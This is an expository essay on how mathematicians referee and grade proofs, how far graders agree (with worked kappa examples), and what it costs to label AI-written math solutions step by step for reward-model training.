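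### Trust in the author

Referees of mathematics papers usually know who the author is. The American Mathematical Society began hiding authors' names at two of its journals in 2022, but referees can often find the paper on a preprint server. Interviewees readily admitted that they read some authors' papers less closely than others. One said that the process would break down if referees checked every paper as closely as they check a new PhD's.

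This trust applies only to areas in which an author has a good record, so referees read an expert's work in a new field more closely. They do the same for authors with a reputation for sloppy papers. An editor who replied to Geist and colleagues went further than most, writing that almost nothing needs checking if the author is well known, but good results from a less familiar author need a full check.

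Time pressure adds to the effect. Geist and colleagues quote a mathematician from another interview study who described refereeing 50 pages by someone famous. In that account, the argument seems plausible, but the referee cannot tell whether a remaining doubt comes from a flaw in the paper or from their own ignorance. With other work waiting, they tend to believe the argument.

Relying on an author's record makes sense if careful authors stay careful, but the record includes only the errors that somebody found. Papers by trusted authors also get less scrutiny, so their errors are less likely to be found. One editor thought the hardest papers were those in which a very good mathematician gives a subtly wrong proof of a difficult technical statement that everybody ends up believing.

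Editors hold the author mainly responsible for correctness, but they also give the referee some responsibility. One editor held the author 100% responsible and the referee 85%. A few complained that younger mathematicians treat refereeing as a service for catching errors, and wait for a journal to accept a result before using it in their own further work. A doubtful step can go unchecked if the author and referee each rely on the other to check it.

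### Negotiating over gaps

Most reports include a list of typos and trivial slips, sometimes several pages long. A step that the referee cannot follow is harder to judge, since it may be wrong or just obvious to other people. One referee wrote in the second round, "I'm not sure why I objected to this proof before!" Another reported a gap but admitted not knowing how serious it was.

When an author fills a gap, the changes may create new ones elsewhere. After two or three rounds of revision, referees start to lose patience. One interviewee recalled an editor's "three strikes" rule, under which the journal rejects a paper if the referee still cannot tell whether it is correct, even if no one has found an error.

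Occasionally neither side can persuade the other. One interviewee had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they both believed was wrong, but they had not found the mistake. Another editor asked several experts for quick opinions on a paper, got no replies, and eventually learned at a party that specialists doubted the result but could not say where it failed. Fermat's test can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. These referees also could not locate the error, but they only suspected there was one and had no test to confirm it.

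A dispute of this kind can continue after publication. In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki posted online a claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix argued that it was not a proof, but in 2021 it appeared in a journal whose chief editor was Mochizuki. When Greiffenhagen described the dispute in 2023, some mathematicians accepted the proof, others thought it flawed, and many were undecided.

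### Should referees check every detail?

Geist and colleagues put this question to 27 editors in March 2009 and received 13 replies. Of the 11 who answered it, six wanted referees to check all proofs in detail and five wanted them to check some. (Frans and Kosolosky reverse these two numbers.) One editor who chose "all" added that in practice it would be enough to find a referee who checked some. The editors' estimates of how long a referee should spend on correctness ranged from 5 to 80 hours, and many declined to give one because the time depends so much on the paper.

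Surveys found similar disagreement among mathematicians about how they check proofs. For *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians about reading published proofs. From these and earlier interviews, they identified three strategies: trusting others who had read the proof, reading line by line, and working through the proof in separate parts. In a follow-up with the same title, Mejia-Ramos and Weber (2014) surveyed 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, more than half of whom had never refereed a paper. Greiffenhagen reports that 54 described their refereeing, and that they differed over whether they check every detail and whether they trust certain authors. Andersen's seven interviewees typically did not check everything.

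Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the questions. Geist and colleagues asked what referees should do, while Andersen asked what they actually do. Many of Greiffenhagen's editors said that a referee would ideally check every line, but that in practice they wanted someone to be fairly confident that the paper was right. Under the American Mathematical Society's guidelines, a referee need only be "reasonably convinced".

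Referee reports are confidential, so readers of a published paper cannot tell which kind of check it received. Frans and Kosolosky suggest that referees say publicly which parts they checked. They also want an online database where authors post the steps they worked out but omitted from the paper, and credit for mathematicians who check or correct published proofs.

### Errors found through use

Editors know that referees miss errors. They rely mainly on other mathematicians to discover any serious mistake in an important result when they use it. Interviewees said that the person who finds the mistake is most often the author. One had withdrawn a paper from *Inventiones Mathematicae* after spotting a serious mistake in the page proofs that the referee had missed. The result was true, and someone else proved it two years later. Another described a PhD student who had checked every calculation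 in a thesis and still reached a conclusion that could not be right, because the thesis relied on a published paper that was wrong.

Some institutions build this period of testing into their rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute pays its million-dollar prizes only if at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally accept the proof.

The defence works best if users read the proofs, but many do not. In Mejia-Ramos and Weber's survey, 72% agreed that it was not uncommon for them to believe a proof because it had appeared in a journal. Frans and Kosolosky quote a professor who assumes that published proofs are correct and reads them for their ideas. *On different reliability standards* (2021) points out that following an argument takes much less effort if the reader assumes that someone has already checked the omitted details.

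Users of a theorem sometimes have little choice but to trust its proof. Frederick Almgren's proof of a fundamental theorem about minimal surfaces runs to 1,728 pages. Thomas Hales, whom Geist and colleagues quote, asked whether the reputations of the author and editors were enough to justify citing it, and said he would feel very fortunate to work through it in a year. Someone who cites a theorem without reading its proof will discover an error in the proof only if the theorem leads to a contradiction. Baker's flawed theorem was used for decades before Duval noticed the missing case.

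More experienced mathematicians seem to rely less on journals. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians’ criteria for accepting theorems and proofs*, surveyed 243 people who had attended workshops at Oberwolfach, a prestigious German research institute. Full professors were less willing than postdocs to accept a theorem because a refereed journal had published it. People who had refereed at least three times were also less willing than those who had never refereed, but only seven respondents had never refereed. A minority accepted only their own step-by-step check. Most also gave some weight to a partial check, to publication, or to the belief that enough other people had checked the proof.

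This last reason has some merit. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), many mathematicians will rely on a proof they haven't checked only after several experts have vouched for it. The argument is that experts with different backgrounds check a proof in different ways, so each additional one makes a substantial error less likely. But that benefit is lost if they all trust the same familiar-looking step, as participants in the seminars on Voevodsky's paper may have done.

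Results that few people use get no such test, and the referee may be the only person outside the author's circle who has read the paper closely. Errors in these papers can still matter, because a neglected result can become important later. The project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem needed Roby's paper decades after it appeared. Some of the interviewees' colleagues say, however, that such errors don't matter, because they harm nobody if the paper goes unread.

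This is one reason editors want to keep refereeing. One of them said, with some exaggeration, that it ensures at least one person reads each paper. They also thought it often improves the writing a good deal and "adds a bit of certainty". Almost all of them trusted refereed papers more than preprints, and some journals refuse papers that depend on work no journal has accepted.

### What self-report leaves out

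None of these studies measured how many errors referees miss. Most interviewees believed that serious mistakes are rare. Greiffenhagen sees some support for this in how mathematicians retell such cases as remarkable stories, but the stories cover only errors that came to light.

The editors who replied to Geist and colleagues estimated that, on average, 52.3% of referees do a good job of checking correctness. The figure was 61.3% at top journals and 42.5% at mid-level ones. Editors see a referee's report, and "I found no mistakes" looks the same whether the referee checked every line or hardly any, so these estimates don't measure the chance that a referee catches an error.

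People can also be mistaken about how they read. In Mejia-Ramos and Weber's survey, 92% agreed that they commonly skim a proof for its main ideas first, but *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) tracked mathematicians' eye movements and found no evidence of skimming.

Geist and colleagues also looked at referees' actual verdicts. Mathematics journals rarely ask for two reports, so the researchers used conferences, where several referees judge each paper. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if referees agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 at one mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 at seven conferences in theoretical computer science. The average for two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences was 0.13.

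These referees were recommending whether to accept a paper, which depends on its importance as well as its correctness. Computer science conferences let referees say that they did not check the details. Two referees also count as agreeing if they overlook the same error or trust the same famous author.

To calculate the share of errors that referees miss, someone would need to know how many they catch and how many remain. Careful readers such as Bergman can help count the errors that remain. The number caught is in the journals' confidential files, and Greiffenhagen did not get access to any journal's archives.

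## Studies in which several graders judge the same proof

Researchers who cannot see journals' files can still give the same proof to several people and compare their verdicts. Most of these experiments are small, and few can establish which verdict is correct, but they show how much the verdict depends on the grader.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of proofs on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even when the graders' verdicts have little to do with each other. Suppose two graders each accept 90% of the proofs they read, and they agree on 85%. If they gave their verdicts at random, both would accept a proof 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would reject it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the largest amount possible:

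kappa = (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.03 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.17

If two graders each accepted 90% of 200 proofs and agreed on 85% of them, each would reject 20 proofs, but they would both reject only five. When one grader rejected a proof, the other would accept it three times out of four. If each grader accepted half of the proofs instead, the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

A high kappa does not mean that the graders are right, and a low one does not show what they disagree about. Two graders of the proof about primes could disagree for at least four reasons:

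| Cause | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A missed error | Only one grader notices that the altered line 3 does not follow | The list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 |
| Different standards for gaps | The original line 3 gives no reason, and only one grader wants one | A rule about which gaps count |
| Different views of severity | Both see that the altered line is wrong, but one takes off one point and the other five | An agreed number of points |
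| Different assumed readers | Only one grader assumes that the class already knows that every whole number above 1 has a prime factor | The course syllabus |

Only a missed error is clearly a grader's mistake. In the other three cases, both graders may have understood the proof perfectly.

### A five-line proof

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, asked eight mathematicians to think aloud while they judged up to eight arguments in number theory. All eight did research and had refereed papers, but none specialised in number theory. Weber told them that students on an introductory proof course had written four of the arguments. One of these was supposed to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. In slightly different words, it goes like this:

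1. Take a whole number n with n² = 3x for some whole number x.
2. So 3 divides n².
3. Writing n² as n × n gives n × n = 3x.
4. Hence 3 divides n.
5. So whenever n² is a multiple of 3, n is too.

The student gives no reason for line 4. If we replace 3 with 4 throughout, the proof reads just as well, but its conclusion is false, since 4 divides 6² = 36 but not 6. The argument works for 3 because 3 is prime, and the student never mentioned that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors.

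All eight mathematicians noticed the gap and knew a theorem that would fill it, but five called the proof invalid, two called it valid, and one would not decide. They were unsure what the class already knew. One of the five reasoned that the students could not have seen the theorem about primes yet, because the exercise would be pointless if they had. One of the two who accepted the proof said it was correct, but students could not use the theorem if they had not proved it. The undecided mathematician would have accepted the proof from Weber but not necessarily from a student.

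This disagreement is about the assumed reader, so studying the five lines more carefully could not have resolved it. The gap is small for a mathematician, who fills it with one standard theorem, but it is the whole exercise for the student, who had to prove what that theorem says about 3 and n × n.

The mathematicians disagreed much less about the other seven arguments. One rejected a sound student proof because its first three lines were awkward. Otherwise, everyone who reached a verdict on an argument reached the same one, and they all rejected the invalid argument that Weber had written as a decoy. But only two of the eight mathematicians had time to read every argument. Four could not decide whether one step in a published proof was justified, so a study that forced them to answer yes or no would have recorded some guesses as verdicts.

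Weber also counted 225 occasions on which a mathematician read a claim that could be judged. They accepted 122 at once, rejected 20 and could not decide on six. In the other 77 cases, they were unsure at first and then found a reason to accept the claim:

| How they convinced themselves | Cases |
|---|---|
| A proof of the missing step | 15 |
| An informal argument | 33 |
| Examples only | 19 |
| Something else | 10 |

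Two people can accept the same step on very different evidence. One proof included the claim that a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4 is not a perfect square. One mathematician proved this by squaring 2k + 1, which gives 4(k² + k) + 1, so the square of an odd number always leaves remainder 1. Another tried 25, 36, 49 and 64, saw only remainders of 0 and 1, tested 24², and accepted the claim. In another proof, a mathematician accepted a general claim about even powers of 3 after checking only 3² + 1 = 10. All three were right, but agreement among graders who only check examples is weaker evidence than agreement among graders who each prove the step.

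### Missed errors or different standards

In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012), Inglis and Alcock tracked the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University as they judged six short proofs, including the four student proofs that Weber had used. Three of the six contained clear mistakes, which the mathematicians reliably caught and the students did not.

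The students did not read significantly faster or slower than the mathematicians, but they spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, as if to work out how one line follows from another. A reader would catch the altered line in the proof about primes in the same way.

The mathematicians disagreed about the three proofs without clear mistakes. They split six to six on one of them, which used the fact that (1 + y/n)ⁿ approaches e^y as n grows and justified this with "By the properties of e". If that limit is the definition of e^y, no further justification is needed. But one mathematician pointed out that courses usually define the logarithm first, as an integral, then use it to define e^y, and only then prove the limit. Someone following that order would want to know whether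 the proof relied on something that came later. Another mathematician thought the proof was probably valid but had "a lot of assumptions sort of hidden under the hood".

Inglis and Alcock suggested a way to test whether such splits come from missed errors. Mathematicians who had simply overlooked a problem should change their minds once someone points it out. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) ran a similar test in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*. The 109 mathematicians in the study disagreed substantially about whether an argument from undergraduate calculus was valid. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason others had given for rejecting it, and most did not change their verdict.

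This suggests that the two sides had different standards for gaps. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, perhaps because they use such calculations routinely and worry less about the conditions. But people also tend to defend an answer they have already given, and a written objection is easier to dismiss than one a colleague makes in person. The mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it, possibly because they had found a specific fault while the others had only failed to find one.

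Inglis and colleagues concluded that mathematicians do not share a single standard of validity. In the talk *Mathematical proof* (2016), the philosopher Marcus Giaquinto argued that the data do not support a stronger version of this claim, that there is probably no objective standard of proof at all. The stronger claim does go further than the experiment, because two people can disagree about how much an author may leave out and still agree about whether the argument would be sound with every step written down.

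A later survey found much more agreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether each of five arguments was a proof. According to Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), more than 98% agreed about three of the arguments, while 62% accepted an unusual one that relied on a computer and 39% accepted an unusual one that relied on a picture. The mathematicians knew that many colleagues might not share their views on the two unusual arguments.

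But nearly everyone accepted the three ordinary proofs, so the 98% shows only that mathematicians recognise standard proofs. As the kappa example shows, graders can agree on most proofs and still disagree about which ones to reject. They agree even less about broader qualities. Inglis and Aberdein, in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, found widespread disagreement about the precision, intricacy, usefulness and beauty of a single proof. The disagreement about precision matters most for grading, because a grader who thinks an author is imprecise has more reason to distrust gaps in the proof.

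### Marks for student proofs

Numerical marks leave more room for disagreement, because graders who find the same fault still have to decide how many points to deduct. Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors’ Evaluation of Students’ Proofs*, had four professors mark six elementary student proofs out of 10. On at least four of the six, their marks differed by three points or more. The professors often considered how well the student seemed to understand the material as well as what was on the page, so two of them could agree about every line of a proof and still form different impressions of the student.

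A 2018 study by Miller, Infante and Weber tested how much a proof's supposed author affects its grade. They interviewed nine mathematicians at a university in the eastern United States and showed them three proofs with some details missing. The interviewer first said that a colleague had presented each proof in a lecture, and later that a student had written it. The mathematicians often gave full marks to a proof they were told was a colleague's and a lower mark to the same proof when told it was a student's.

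Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, went back to these interviews to find out why. One proof was about a relation between angles in which x is related to y if sin²x + cos²y = 1. The shortened version never says what kind of numbers x, y and z are. One mathematician would take off marks for leaving this out only if the course had emphasised it. Another proof showed that the 100 consecutive whole numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101 include no primes, where 101! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 101, because the first is divisible by 2, the second by 3, and so on. One mathematician was happy with the short version from a student on an advanced course but not from a beginner.

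The context also made a difference. Three of the nine said they would forgive gaps in an exam that they would penalise in homework, where students have more time. Another said she became stricter as the semester went on. In a colleague's lecture, five of the nine did not mind the gaps, and one thought it was good to leave something for the students to work out.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of authorship. Each mathematician saw the colleague's version first, so being told later that a student had written it strongly hinted that the answer should change. From the second proof onwards, the interviewer also showed the short student version next to a complete one, which made the missing details easier to notice.

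In Weber's interviews, six of the eight mathematicians said they would check a student's proof differently from a colleague's. Four were more likely to assume that a doubtful claim was wrong if a student had made it. One said that giving every student the benefit of the doubt would mean never finishing grading. Referees trust well-known authors for a similar reason.

A teacher can reasonably want more detail from a beginner than from a colleague. So if AI developers ask graders only whether a proof is valid, without saying who it is for, each grader will imagine a different reader, and the labels will vary for reasons unrelated to the model's mathematics.

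### Scores for AI-written proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) describes ProofBench, a dataset of 435 solutions that three AI models wrote to 145 competition problems. Five experts with experience of national olympiads or similar competitions scored the solutions from 0 to 7, using a marking scheme for each problem. They first graded some solutions together to align their judgements.

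The dataset's project page reports over 90% agreement on the 40% of solutions that more than one expert graded, but does not define agreement. The revised paper reports 87.5% agreement on 41% of the solutions, counting scores as agreeing if they are within one point of each other. A 6 and a 7 therefore agree, even though only the 7 is a perfect solution. About 178 solutions had more than one grader, so on about 22 of them the scores were at least two points apart.

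Experts would also often agree by chance on this scale, because the scores bunch together, with a median of only 1. As a rough model, suppose half of the scores are 0 or 1, a fifth are 6 or 7 and the rest lie in between, spread evenly within each group. Two experts who picked scores at random from this distribution would be within one point of each other about 40% of the time. The agreement beyond chance, calculated in the same way as kappa, would then be (0.875 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40), or about 0.79.

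That is good agreement, but it was helped by the many solutions that were worth almost nothing, which experts rarely disagree about. Nearly complete solutions with one doubtful step are harder to grade, and a single figure for the whole set does not show how well the experts agreed on those. The experts also settled their disputes by discussion, so the final scores are partly a group decision.

### The same verdict but a different step

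Graders who agree that a proof is wrong may disagree about where the error is. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on the verdict and on the error's location separately. One qualified mathematician judged 600 AI-written answers to university textbook problems in six subjects, and a second judged 180 of them without seeing the first one's labels. Both had a reference solution and a copy of the answer divided into numbered steps. If they rejected an answer, they recorded the first step with a substantive error.

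The two graders gave the same verdict on 89.4% of the 180 answers (kappa 0.77). Among the answers that both rejected, they chose the same step 52.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 43% to 62%) and steps at most one apart 76.9% of the time.

This is far better than guessing. In a ten-step answer, two people picking steps at random would choose the same step 10% of the time and be within one step of each other 28% of the time. But disagreements about whether to reject an answer add to disagreements about which step is wrong. If each grader rejects half of all answers, then when one rejects an answer, the other has an 89% chance of rejecting it too, but only a 47% chance of also naming the same step.

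Some of these differences come from how people divide and describe a proof. Another student proof in Weber's study tries to show that n is a multiple of 3, but its second line writes n as 3m, which assumes the conclusion. The mathematicians rejected the proof as soon as they noticed this. Annie and John Selden, who had used the same proof in an earlier study, pointed out that an assumption is not in itself a false inference and ruins a proof only if the argument relies on it. One grader could therefore put the first error in the line that makes the assumption, and another in the line that uses it. Steps in Fang and colleagues' data can also be whole paragraphs, because a program split the answer at every blank line if the model had not numbered its steps.

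Differing conventions are less likely to explain the disagreement when the chosen steps are further apart, as they were for 23% of the answers that both graders rejected. Suppose that step 2 of an answer has a gap and step 7 contains a false claim. A strict grader marks step 2, while a lenient one accepts the gap and marks step 7. They agree that the answer is wrong, but their labels for the first error are five steps apart. The same disagreement occurs if step 2 contains a real error that the second grader misses.

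A third expert reviewed every answer on which the verdicts differed, and any that a grader found unjudgeable or was unsure about. If two confident graders rejected an answer at different steps, the procedure did not require anyone to decide which grader was right. A dataset that records only verdicts would not show this disagreement.

Graders can correctly reject a flawed proof without having a valid objection to it. In a 2005 study by Alcock and Weber, 13 mathematics students judged a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of the six gave a legitimate mathematical reason. Scoring only the verdicts would have credited all six with finding the flaw.

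### What a marking scheme can fix

A marking scheme decides in advance how many points each part of a proof is worth. One of the ProofBench problems, from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The scheme looks like this:

| Part of the solution | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case | 1 |
| Show that two related polynomials both have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
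| Deduce that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have only distinct real roots | 2 |

The third part uses two equations, r₁b + c = 0 and r₂b + c = 0, where b and c are neighbouring coefficients. Subtracting them gives (r₁ − r₂)b = 0, which implies that b, and therefore c, is 0 only if r₁ and r₂ are different. The problem guarantees this by stating that no root is repeated, but a solution might not mention it. A lenient grader would ignore the omission, while a strict one might call it a missing condition and give no credit for the deduction. The scheme deducts one point for it.

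So a grading scheme can largely remove disagreement about how serious a fault is, at least for faults that its author thought of. It can also settle what the reader is assumed to know by specifying which theorems a solution may use. One sentence of this kind would have resolved the experts' disagreement about the five-line proof.

Grading schemes leave some room for interpretation. Suppose a solution to the olympiad problem is perfect except for a partial proof in the last part. That proof earns one point out of two, for a total of 6, but the scheme also limits the total to 5 if that part is flawed. Two careful graders could give 5 and 6, and ProofBench would count this as agreement. Grading a solution that takes a completely different route also requires judgement, so Ma and colleagues told their experts to use the scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist.

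It is not clear how much a marking scheme improves agreement. Ma and colleagues used schemes for ProofBench because, according to their slides, partial credit is highly subjective and inconsistent without one, but they did not test this by having experts grade the same solutions both ways. The nearest comparison is with Moore's professors, whose marks often differed by three points out of 10. The ProofBench experts look much more consistent, but they had also practised together, and many of the solutions they graded were clearly bad. Moore also compared four graders at a time, and the highest and lowest of four marks are usually further apart than two marks chosen at random.

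A scheme can also make graders more consistent without making them more accurate. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the ProofBench schemes from reference solutions, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality, which leaves about 22 problems with a weaker scheme. If a scheme gives too many points for an easy step, everyone who follows it will give the same wrong mark. AI graders came closer to the experts' scores when they had the scheme, but this is weak evidence that they became more accurate, because the experts had used it too.

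A grading scheme is least able to fix disagreement caused by missed errors. It directs graders to particular steps, which helps if the error is in one of them. An error in a step that the scheme treats as routine may become harder to find, because all the graders are focusing on the same few steps.

Suppose two graders read 100 flawed proofs, and each finds the error in 80. If they work independently, they both find it in 64 and both miss it in four. They disagree on the other 32, which go to a third expert. If that expert always recognises an error that someone has pointed out, only the four flawed proofs that both graders missed are accepted. Now suppose a marking scheme leads both graders to find the errors in the same 80 proofs. They never disagree, so the third expert has nothing to review and 20 flawed proofs are accepted.

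## Cost records: labelling solutions step by step

AI developers need verdicts on thousands of solutions, so the time each verdict takes limits what they can train and test models on. In a typical school problem, a fraction equals 2/5, its denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the task is to find the numerator, which is 14. A program can give a model's solution an outcome label by comparing its final answer with 14, but process labels require someone to judge every line.

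*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the benefit of labelling individual steps. If a ten-line solution ends in a wrong answer, an outcome label shows only that there is a mistake somewhere, while process labels show where the first mistake is and that the lines before it are sound. The paper compares reward models (models that score solutions) trained on each kind of label, and the one trained on process labels was better at picking out correct solutions.

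A proof has no final answer for a program to check, so even an outcome label requires someone to check the steps. Lightman and colleagues point out that judging such a solution amounts to looking for its first mistake. Outcome labels and step labels for proofs are therefore both expensive and cost about the same.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

When a problem has a final answer, checking only that answer misses many errors in the reasoning. For *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions by two AI models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with a definite answer. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning, and each judgement went through three rounds of review by different experts.

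| Source of problems | Problems | Correct answers | Correct answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training data set | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| Total | 146 | 117 | 58 |

Half of the correct answers came from faulty reasoning. One common fault was guessing, in which the model spotted a pattern in a few examples and asserted that it held in general. Training on outcome labels would have rewarded all 59 flawed solutions.

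The zero for the International Mathematical Olympiad comes from only 13 solutions, so the true share of sound reasoning could be as high as about 25%. The standard was also strict, since a single gap or miscalculation made the whole solution unsound. Newer models may do better. But Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found the same fault in another model's solutions, and it became more common as the problems got harder.

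### Rules for labelling

Before anyone can label steps, someone has to decide where each one begins and ends. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of how well models find errors, reformatted its solutions first because blank lines split them into steps of uneven size. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had each of three leading models mark the steps in its own olympiad solutions, and dropped responses made up of a few long, dense steps.

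The project must also decide what to do after the first error. Lightman's labellers stopped there. Pandit's annotators labelled every step, and counted a step as wrong if it relied in any way on an earlier wrong one. If step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong, although the addition in step 2 is fine. (An examiner who allows for "error carried forward" would accept step 2.)

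In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts read the whole proof and separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction can fix. They recorded the first fatal error and any recoverable errors before it.

These choices can change most of the labels on a proof. The following argument tries to show that if p is a prime above 3, then p² − 1 is divisible by 24:

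1. Let p be a prime above 3. It is not 2, so it is odd.
2. Write p = 2k + 1. Since p is above 3, k is at least 3.
3. Then p² − 1 = 4k² + 4k, which is divisible by 4.
4. One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is divisible by 3, and it is not p. Both p − 1 and p + 1 are even. So their product, p² − 1, is divisible by 6.
5. Since p² − 1 is divisible by 4 and by 6, it is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.
6. We chose p freely, so the claim holds for every prime above 3.

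Line 2 makes a minor error, since the prime 5 gives k = 2 and the lower bound on k should therefore be 2, not 3. No later step depends on this bound. Line 5 makes a more serious error, because a number divisible by both 4 and 6, such as 12, need not be divisible by 24.

| Line | Rules of Pandit and colleagues | Rules of Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | No error |
| 2 | Wrong | Recoverable error |
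| 3 | Wrong, because it uses line 2 | No error |
| 4 | Correct | No error |
| 5 | Wrong | Fatal error |
| 6 | Wrong, because it uses line 5 | No label needed |

Under the first set of rules, four of the six lines are wrong and the first error is in line 2. Under the second, there are two errors, and the one that matters is in line 5. Lightman's labellers would have stopped at line 2 without recording the mistake in line 5. An AI checker that named line 5 as the first error would therefore be marked right or wrong depending on whose labels it was graded against.

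Even under fixed rules, the label for line 5 is debatable. Either k or k + 1 is even, so 4k(k + 1) is divisible by 8, which together with the factor of 3 in line 4 completes the proof. One annotator could call this fix a minor correction, while another could say the missing factor of 2 was the hard part of the problem. Kong's annotators flag such cases for discussion.

Inherited errors also inflate the totals. Pandit and colleagues report that 780 of their 1,860 steps, or 42%, are wrong, but that count includes steps whose only fault is that they rely on an earlier wrong step, so it is higher than the number of separate mistakes the models made.

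Kong and colleagues had labellers read the whole proof because the earliest error is often trivial. In one example, a model tries to prove that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which is easy to fix. Step 9 concludes that the circle is the shortest curve because any shortest curve would have to be a circle, but the proof never shows that a shortest curve exists. The same reasoning would prove that 1 is the largest positive whole number, because every other one has a square larger than itself, so only 1 could be the largest. A labeller who stopped at the first error would have recorded the sign mistake and missed the serious error in step 9.

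However, Kong's scoring counts a proof as correct only if it has no errors of either kind. The proof about p² − 1 would still count as incorrect if line 5 were repaired, because of the slip in line 2.

Missing cases need their own rule because the error is something the author left out. Pandit's annotators mark the last step of the proof as wrong if the overall argument omits a case. If the proof of an intermediate result omits a case, they mark the step that states that result. The rule is somewhat arbitrary, but without it, two annotators who noticed the same missing case could easily mark different steps.

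### What people's labels cost

Lightman and colleagues released their step labels in 2023 as PRM800K. The labelled solutions were a model's attempts at problems from MATH, a collection of school-competition problems. Labellers produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. After removing quality-control items and steps that labellers could not complete, the team had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly 11 per solution.

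Candidates for the main phase first labelled 30 test questions on which the researchers had already marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call wrong. To qualify, they had to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. The main phase had ten rounds, each with 10 to 20 hidden check questions. The team removed labellers whose work declined too much and used common mistakes to teach the others. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, so that they would not favour one method.

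Labellers could mark a step positive, negative or neutral. The paper's main text uses "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading, while the appendix uses it for steps that are correct and easy to check but make no progress. The team could decide later whether to count neutral steps as right or wrong.

To get more from each hour of labelling, the team mostly chose solutions that its current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong, since the reward model had to be mistaken about at least one step. In a smaller experiment, where a large reward model replaced the human labellers, one label on a solution chosen this way was worth about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. This method requires a program that can tell when the final answer is wrong, so it does not carry over to proofs.

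In one sample record from PRM800K, labelling a solution whose first error was in its third line took 4 minutes and 38 seconds. A single record cannot give an average, but harder mathematics clearly takes much longer to label. Pandit and colleagues used 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, to label 200 responses to olympiad-level problems. The annotators had the official solutions and could use software, including language models. Each response went through one round of grading and three of review. Grading took 90 minutes on average and review took 63, and the longest response took up to four hours.

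It is not obvious whether the 63 minutes covers one round of review or all three, but the reported total of "over 500 hours" helps to settle it:

| If 63 minutes covers | Minutes per response | Hours per response | Hours for 200 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of review | 90 + 3 × 63 = 279 | 4.65 | 930 |
| All three rounds | 90 + 63 = 153 | 2.55 | 510 |

The second reading fits, so each review round took about 21 minutes. At 2.55 hours per response, 1,000 responses would take 2,550 hours, or about 64 forty-hour weeks. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the work would cost about $127 per response, or $127,500 for all 1,000. The average response had 9.3 steps, so each step took about 16 minutes of expert time.

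At that rate, labelling as many solutions as PRM800K contains would take about 191,000 hours, or 96 years of full-time work for one person. A project of that size is possible for school problems but hard to imagine for olympiad proofs, because far fewer people are qualified to label them.

Thirty graduate students and ten reviewers spent two months on *MathDebugger* (2025), a data set of faulty mathematics questions and answers, at a cost of about $50,000. That covered both checking the questions and finding the earliest error that invalidated an answer. Two reviewers checked each label, and the project threw out the work of any annotator whose accuracy fell below 90%.

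Disagreement between annotators raises the cost of labelling. *ProcessBench* had three experts with doctoral-level mathematics look for the first error in each solution, added up to two more if they disagreed, and discarded the solution if five could not settle it. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set of scientific and logical reasoning, also started with three annotators per solution and discarded about 15% of its samples. At that rate, a project needs at least 3.5 readings for every solution it keeps. The remaining solutions are also easier to label than the original set, because the discarded ones include those on which experts could not agree.

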